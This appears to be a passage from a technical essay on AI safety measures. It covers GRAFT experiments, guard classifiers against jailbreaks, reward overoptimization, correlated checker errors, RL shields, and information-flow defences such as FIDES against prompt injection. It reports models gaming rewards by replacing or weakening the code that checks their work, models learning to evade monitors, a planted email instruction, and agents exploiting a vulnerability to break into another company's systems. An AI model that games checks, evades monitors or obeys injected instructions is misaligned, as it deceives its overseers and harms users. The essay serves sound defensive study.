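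In the main task, Qwen3-8B had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution with the code that checks it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting a rule from the check, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the first of these. When the researchers penalized detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted a rule from it in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never cheated once the researchers had deleted the extra weights. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

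The control experiment shows that the routing was necessary. When both sets of weights learned from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion. But the main experiment doesn't test absorption of undetected cheating, because the model never adopted the undetected kinds under GRAFT. The detectable kind already earned the full reward, so adopting others would not have increased it.

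Six simpler tasks with a much smaller model provide a better test because some undetected cheating did develop in them. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor could not detect "indeed". In all six tasks, GRAFT avoided the undetected cheating that penalties encouraged. But Ward and colleagues also penalized detected cheating in these tasks whenever the kept weights acted alone, so routing may not fully explain the result.

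Deleting a disposition also leaves intact the abilities it relied on. The Qwen model can still write code that always passes a test, so it could learn to cheat again if a developer continued training it on the same faulty reward without GRAFT. Cheating would again earn points, and no rule would keep the behavior out of the remaining weights.

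## Guard models trained apart from the model they check

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability in place and have a second model, called a guard model, check what the first one reads and writes. The guard model scores each text, usually by estimating the probability that it is harmful. Ordinary code then blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed harm costs H and a wrongful refusal costs F. Blocking is better on average when pH > (1 − p)F, or

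p > F / (F + H)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the guard should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, most of what even an accurate guard blocks can be harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a guard catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It then blocks 95 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones.

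### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They had a language model write examples of each kind, then fine-tuned other language models to tell permitted content from forbidden content.

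One guard reads the user's message. A second reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after every token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system can't take back words the user has already seen, so the later stages of training score the second guard on its highest estimate so far instead of its latest one.

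The researchers tested two versions. The first was a strict prototype, and they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

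For the later version, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while holding false alarms below fixed limits. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without the guards. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The results of the long human test don't apply to this version, so no single trial had shown either version to be both resistant to attack and practical to use.

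The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first replaced the two guards with one that reads the question and answer together, because some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the question. Unlike Chrome's critic, which is safer because it reads less, this guard improved when it was given more to read.

They then made the system cheaper. In the final design, a probe reads the main model's own internal activity, which the computer has already calculated, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model for a closer look. The score for that traffic is a weighted average of the two. The table counts an attack as a serious failure if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

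| System | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then large guard | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large guard | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system in the last row uses about 40 times less compute than the one in the second row. The gain in protection is less certain because there were so few failures. At the first row's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. The new design explains little of the drop in refusal rate from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which Cunningham and colleagues use as a comparison,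 because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own table.

### What separate weights protect

Training the main model doesn't change the guard's weights, so no amount of this training makes the guard more lenient. It still gives the same text the same score. The code that blocks flagged answers can also fail. In the 2025 test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged the answer.

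Users are affected by the guard's miss rate, which depends on both models:

miss rate = P(g_φ(y) < τ | y is harmful), where y comes from the main model with weights θ

Here g_φ is the guard's score and τ is the threshold. Both can stay fixed while a change in θ alters which harmful texts the guard has to judge, so a guard that recognises 95% of harmful answers today may recognise a smaller share next year.

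The probe's weights stay fixed, like an ordinary guard's, but the probe is more vulnerable to changes in the main model. It reads that model's internal activity, and further training can change what the activity represents. Anthropic's researchers developed the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and used the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the final system. A developer would need to test the probe again, and perhaps retrain it, after every update to the main model.

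### When the guard's score becomes a target

The miss rate can rise if the guard's score is used to train the main model or to select among its outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and used those as the judges.

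They optimized language models against these judges in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score is the reward. The researchers measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score R starts at zero and follows these curves:

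best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how fast that benefit erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mainly to answers becoming unlike those the judge learned from. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the judge's score keeps rising. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the true score to 0.66.

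Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β, and judges trained on more comparisons were also less prone to overoptimization. However, all the main experiments used one kind of task, and the language models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

More recent training methods can produce the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned from a judge that scored its answers against written criteria. On difficult medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell, while the judge's score climbed to 72%. But an imperfect judge doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every true score, which makes every score wrong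 but doesn't change which answer scores highest.

How much optimization a judge can support depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the improvement in true score under simplified assumptions:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the permitted divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons the judge was trained on, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term comes from the fact that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve isn't far above the average. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

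In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, the best achievable score grew about this slowly. The exact formula is less certain, because log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M) for the smallest judges. Under either formula, a developer who optimizes harder without collecting much more data will soon exceed what the judge can support.

Models trained against a monitor have learned to evade it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that strong optimization pushes a model towards behaviour its evaluator can't detect. Using a guard's score as a reward can also alter the model's reasoning, an effect called feedback spillover.

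Selection can have a similar effect without any training. In Chrome, the planner tries again after the critic rejects an action. If a guard misses 10% of harmful proposals and attempts are independent, a planner that keeps proposing harmful actions has a 41% chance of getting one through within five attempts. Handing control back to the user after repeated failures limits the number of attempts. Developers also select against the guard when they release the version of a model that it flags least often, so it would be better to keep a second guard only for measurement.

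Retraining the judge on the model's new outputs helps, but each added round tends to help less. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading reinforcement learning over k rounds, with a fresh judge in each, adds βd log k to the true score. Three rounds add about 1.1βd, and nine rounds add twice as much. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations, where over-optimization decreased with each round but the improvement began to level off after three.

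### Shared mistakes

A guard can also fail because it resembles the model it checks, even if its score never influences that model. Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases and its guard misses 10% of those failures. Then undetected failures make up 1% of all cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the guard misses 60% of the failures because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model, that share rises to 6%. A test using other models' errors might still show a 10% miss rate, and a developer who relied on it would underestimate the undetected failures sixfold. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that a checker must be tested on the errors of the model it will check.

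The clearest evidence on models that check themselves comes from questions about medical images. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six models, in a fresh context, whether their own answers were right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model wrote them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

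Even with the proposed answer hidden, models that answered the question from scratch repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. The models were fairly small and were tested on a difficult kind of question. They accepted fewer wrong answers on general images.

Using a different model as the guard helps, but often less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Suppose a guard answers each question itself, accepts the main model's answer only if it matches its own, and is wrong on half of the questions the main model gets wrong. It would then miss 30% of the main model's errors, compared with 17% if wrong answers were random. Models from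 the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

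In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a mathematics benchmark. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. An incorrect answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so a few faulty problems could change the figure considerably. On another set of questions, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies, so switching companies reduced the correlation only slightly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

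Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check whether the work of AI agents met written requirements. The sets of cases they got wrong overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming. Their errors may still be correlated, since two unrelated checkers that each err on 10% of cases would share only about 5% of their combined errors. Even so, a second checker could catch many of the first one's mistakes. How often two models make the same mistakes also depends heavily on which models are paired. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the rate of shared wrong answers on a set of difficult science questions ranges from 0.021 to 0.465 across pairs.

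### More checks and different checks

An added guard helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* gives each error its own probability a of getting past a check. If k similar guards each run a separate check, the share of errors that pass all of them is the average of aᵏ across errors. When a is 0.1 for every error, two guards let 1% through and three let 0.1% through. But if a is 1 for a tenth of the errors and 0 for the rest, any number of guards lets 10% through.

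Voting has the same limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so blocking traffic whenever any guard flags it might work better. But 15 guards that each wrongly block 0.05% of traffic could together wrongly block up to 0.75%.

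A different method of checking may help more than a different supplier. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separately trained guard were less similar than scores from two separately trained guards, and that combining the probe with a guard gave better protection than combining two guards. Jin and colleagues improved checking without changing the model. They had it identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer.

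### Bengio's non-agentic guard

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a guard trained for a different objective from the model it checks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it a Scientist AI. It is trained to explain what people say and do instead of imitating them. It estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability passes a threshold.

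The strongest case for training a guard separately is that one fine-tuned from a chatbot could share the chatbot's dispositions as well as its gaps in knowledge. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit developing the idea, warns that systems trained to imitate people and achieve outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it. If an agent and its guard both developed such goals, the guard might let harmful actions pass. A predictor has no such incentive if its training reward doesn't depend on what happens after it answers.

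The predictor should also weigh several explanations of the evidence. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a theory under which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory under which the chance is 30%. The combined probability of harm is about 3.1%, so a guard with a 1% threshold would block the action. A guard that considered only the more likely theory would allow it.

Critics doubt that prediction can be cleanly separated from agency. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as agents. For example, a capable predictor might form hypotheses about itself and about how people respond to its answers. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, replies with a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a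 coordinated way across many questions. Bengio argues that this coordination is rare in a network's random starting weights and that training does not directly reward it.

The proof depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are, which someone who expects agency to emerge easily can reject. It also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not those of an agent that someone builds around the predictor. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the approach is more compatible with agency than people had understood, and said the earlier explanations could have been better.

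Even an honest guard could miss the same danger as the agent if the two learn from much the same text. Bengio's design partly addresses this, since a well-calibrated predictor should be unsure about unfamiliar actions and therefore block more of them. This also causes more false alarms, especially for agents doing new scientific work. Another objection is practical: leading models are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that a guard built by a different method could arrive too late.

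*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests using the guard during an agent's training, to evaluate the agent's behaviour and propose safer changes. If a developer turned those evaluations into a reward, the agent would learn to score well with the guard, and could do so by exploiting the guard's errors even if the guard were honest. The paper leaves open whether the guard could guarantee safety, particularly if the agent hides its goals, and suggests that stronger guarantees would require limits on the agent's design too.

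## Fixed checks and permissions outside the learned parts

Ordinary code can sometimes give a stronger guarantee than a guard model, whose miss rate can rise even while its weights stay fixed. If someone proves that no sequence of actions the code allows can break a rule, the proof covers every policy an agent could learn, so it still holds after further training. Such proofs exist for shields, which filter the actions of reinforcement-learning agents, and for information-flow control, which tracks where a language-model agent's data came from.

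### A shield on a small grid

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter between an agent and its environment. The designer supplies a safety rule stating what must never happen and a simplified model of what the environment can do. Before training starts, a program works out which actions could lead to a violation.

Suppose a robot moves on eight squares:

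| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | | | goal |
| B | | | ice | lava |

The robot can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. On the ice it slides east whatever it tries. The rule is that it must never enter the lava. The program starts with W₀, the set of all squares except the lava, and repeatedly shrinks it:

W_{k+1} = the squares in W_k where at least one action leads only to squares in W_k

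The first round removes B3, because a robot on the ice can't avoid the lava. The second round removes nothing, since the robot can stay put on any of the other six squares. The shield then blocks every action that could take the robot out of those six squares: east from B2, south from A3 and south from A4. The rule forbids only lava, but the shield also keeps the robot off the ice. The robot can still learn any route along the six remaining squares.

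Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds and can let in two litres per second. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 the tank could reach 100 before the valve can close.

The robot starts inside the final set W. Every action the shield allows keeps it there, and every square in W has at least one such action. So the robot never reaches the lava, whichever allowed actions it takes.

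The theorem assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. It also assumes that the simplified model includes everything the environment can do, and that the shield receives correct information about the state and remains switched on. A further assumption, that the agent can see the shield's state, affects whether learning converges but not safety. If the designer left the ice out of the model, the shield would let the robot walk onto it. Formally, the shield's guarantee no longer applies once the environment does something the model rules out.

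In simulation, a program can produce the model. For example, the toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates one from a grid world with lava, but nobody can generate a model of a real street this way.

### Agents that lose their shield

The theorem covers the agent and shield together, but the agent alone may have learned very little about safety. In one version of Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and the agent learns as if its own choice had earned the resulting reward. The agent can then earn the highest possible reward while still choosing unsafe actions.

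*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the effect in a two-player version of the game Snake, where a player can win by collecting apples or by making the opponent crash. Some agents also received a penalty whenever the shield blocked an action. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
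|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with a shield. Without one, the agent that had trained without a shield did best, presumably because it had crashed often enough to learn what causes crashes. Penalties for blocked moves helped but didn't fully replace that experience.

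At first sight, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found the opposite. They trained agents on six grid tasks, removed the shield after 1,000 episodes and kept training. These are average numbers of violations over 5,000 episodes after learning:

| Shield | Violations |
|---|---|
| Never used | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 502 |
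| Phased out gradually | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 |

These agents could learn from their mistakes after losing the shield, whereas the Snake agents were tested as soon as it was removed. Rewards in these tasks were also rare, and unshielded agents often failed to find them. A shield can therefore help an agent learn safe habits, particularly if its designers phase it out slowly. But the theorem doesn't cover those habits, because they are learned.

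### Shields that allow some risk

Sometimes no available action is completely safe. A probabilistic shield estimates the chance that each action will lead to a violation and blocks actions whose chance is above a threshold. The shield for Snake does this during play and allows the safest action if none is below the threshold.

Small risks can add up. An agent that took an independent 1% risk 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one violation. If risky moves earn more reward, training will favour an agent that takes as much risk as the fixed threshold allows.

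*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) also suggests loosening the threshold when an agent stops making progress and restoring it when progress resumes. The shield's strictness then depends on the agent's behaviour, so if risky actions brought enough reward, an agent could in principle learn to stall until the shield loosened.

### Following an email through FIDES

Language-model agents rarely work in environments that anyone can model completely. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to data and checks them before each use of a tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES system, which labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.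 If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

FIDES can enforce two policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted data didn't influence it. Information may go only to people its label allows to read it.

A language model's output could depend on anything it has read, so once a planner reads an untrusted email, every later action it proposes counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the planner and gives it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.

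Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest three emails as a Slack message, and one email contains an instruction to send private mail to a stranger. FIDES handles the task as follows:

1. The planner requests the emails. The software fetches them, labels their text as untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name.
2. The planner tells the quarantined model to summarise the variable. That model reads the hostile instruction but can't send anything. The software stores its summary in a second variable, also untrusted.
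3. The planner requests a Slack message to the user, with the second variable as its text. The choice of tool and recipient came from the user's request, so it is trusted, and the user may read the emails. The policy allows the message.

ASIDE also labels untrusted text, but its model has to learn to act on the label, whereas in FIDES ordinary code does this. The hostile email could still make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary, because this policy doesn't require the message text to be trusted.

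Other tasks require the planner to have some information from an email, such as whether it contains a meeting request. The design allows the quarantined model to return a yes-or-no answer that the planner can see. An outsider can influence that answer but can't use it to deliver new instructions.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, fixes more in advance. Its planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., *CaMeLoT*, 2026). An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source and permitted readers of each value, and checks every tool call against a policy.

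### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary planner with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
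| FIDES, no policy | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without a policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With a policy, no attacks succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases they considered wrongly scored or permitted by the policy. So FIDES's main advantage over an ordinary planner with a policy is that it usually completes more tasks. But the researchers had labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks target as untrusted, so the test couldn't show what happens when somebody forgets a label.

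Policy checks still reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes when it uses a newer model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of the 48 attempts without policy checks and 18 with them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system that enforces policies with a type checker, which rejects a forbidden program before it runs. According to Garby and colleagues, the system's score on Slack tasks fell from 15 out of 21 to 8 when its policies were on. Some tasks conflict with any strict policy. In banking, for example, users ask the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specifies, so untrusted text has to determine a payment.

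Garby and colleagues' own agent avoids this problem by letting the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it sees the data. The agent also tests its program in a simulated environment, so errors caused by real data can't influence the final version. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 attempts with its checks on. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Preventing the planner from approving data blocks this attack, but with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, it also reduced completed attempts from 36 to 30.

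Planning in advance is harder on less predictable tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the planner needs documentation of each tool's output format, because it writes code to process results it hasn't seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for operating a computer averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

Labels can also spread until they block useful work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents whose labels can only become stricter. Connecting agents directly reduced this spread, because sensitive data no longer passed through intermediaries. Confining sensitive tools to a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented the spread entirely. Systems therefore need some way to relax labels, which creates another opportunity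 for mistakes. When a check fails, *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue instead of abandoning the task. It reports task completion rates between 64.2% and 91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected episodes.

### Wrong inputs and missing rules

If the robot's camera reports B1 when the robot is on B2, the shield will let it step east onto the ice. A logical rule that relies on a misread symbol fails in the same way. In Alshiekh and colleagues' test on the submarine game Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the simulator's internal state, so the test avoided this problem.

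Carr and colleagues address part of this problem by tracking every state that fits the robot's observations so far. If the robot could be on B1 or B2, their shield blocks the move east. This works only if the tracked states always include the true one, and a camera error that the designer didn't model could rule it out.

For a language-model agent, the equivalent error is a wrong label. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no attack in it. The policy would then depend on a learned guard again.

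Even with correct input, a check can fail if its rule is incomplete. The robot's shield would let the robot run into a person because the rule covers only lava. Similarly, *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has a separate policy, the system's guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete. Some requirements also can't be checked one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate an incident before it finishes. No single tool call breaks this rule, so their system examines the whole program before running it.

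### Harm through permitted actions

A policy can work as written and still let an agent do harm with permitted tools. To measure this, *Sapien* (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and looks for any permitted sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the harmful call directly. Ordinary attack tests are less informative about a fixed check, because a model that resists manipulation can make a weak policy look strong. In the banking tests, Garby and colleagues classified 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack as needing an action that the agent's program wouldn't contain, so the policy matters mainly for the other 47.

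The threat model also usually treats the planner as trusted, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states. If training gave the planner a harmful goal, it could write a harmful program without reading any outside text, and the labels would mark that program as trusted. The rules about who may read data would still limit where the program could send information, but not necessarily whom it could pay.

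FIDES's confidentiality proof covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch the order or timing of tool calls may still infer something about private data. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found indirect flows that its labels miss. They proved a stronger property for their own system and checked the proof by computer, but it doesn't cover timing.

Many systems ask the user to approve actions that the policy would otherwise block. If the user approves every request, the policy no longer protects against those actions. *APPA* warns that frequent requests cause fatigue, as do Costa and colleagues. If approvals also served as a reward, training would favour requests that users accept, including misleading ones.

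### When training can weaken the guarantee

More training can't weaken the guarantee itself if four conditions hold:

- Every action passes through the check.
- Training can't change the check's code, rules or environment model.
- The check's inputs stay accurate whatever the agent learns.
- No learned part can relax the rules.

A shield that relaxes its restrictions when its agent stalls fails the last condition. An agent whose planner can approve untrusted data also fails it, and the two successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent worked through such approval.

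The first condition depends on ordinary software security. Gregory and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof about permitted tool calls doesn't cover an agent that finds a way to act without going through those calls. Training that makes agents better at finding software flaws makes such a bypass more likely.

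Even when all four conditions hold, training can teach an agent to use more of what the rules permit. Developers can also change the rules. If a bank's assistant completes 18 of 48 attempts with its checks on and 32 with them off, the bank has a reason to add exceptions. Each exception needs a new argument that the system is still safe.
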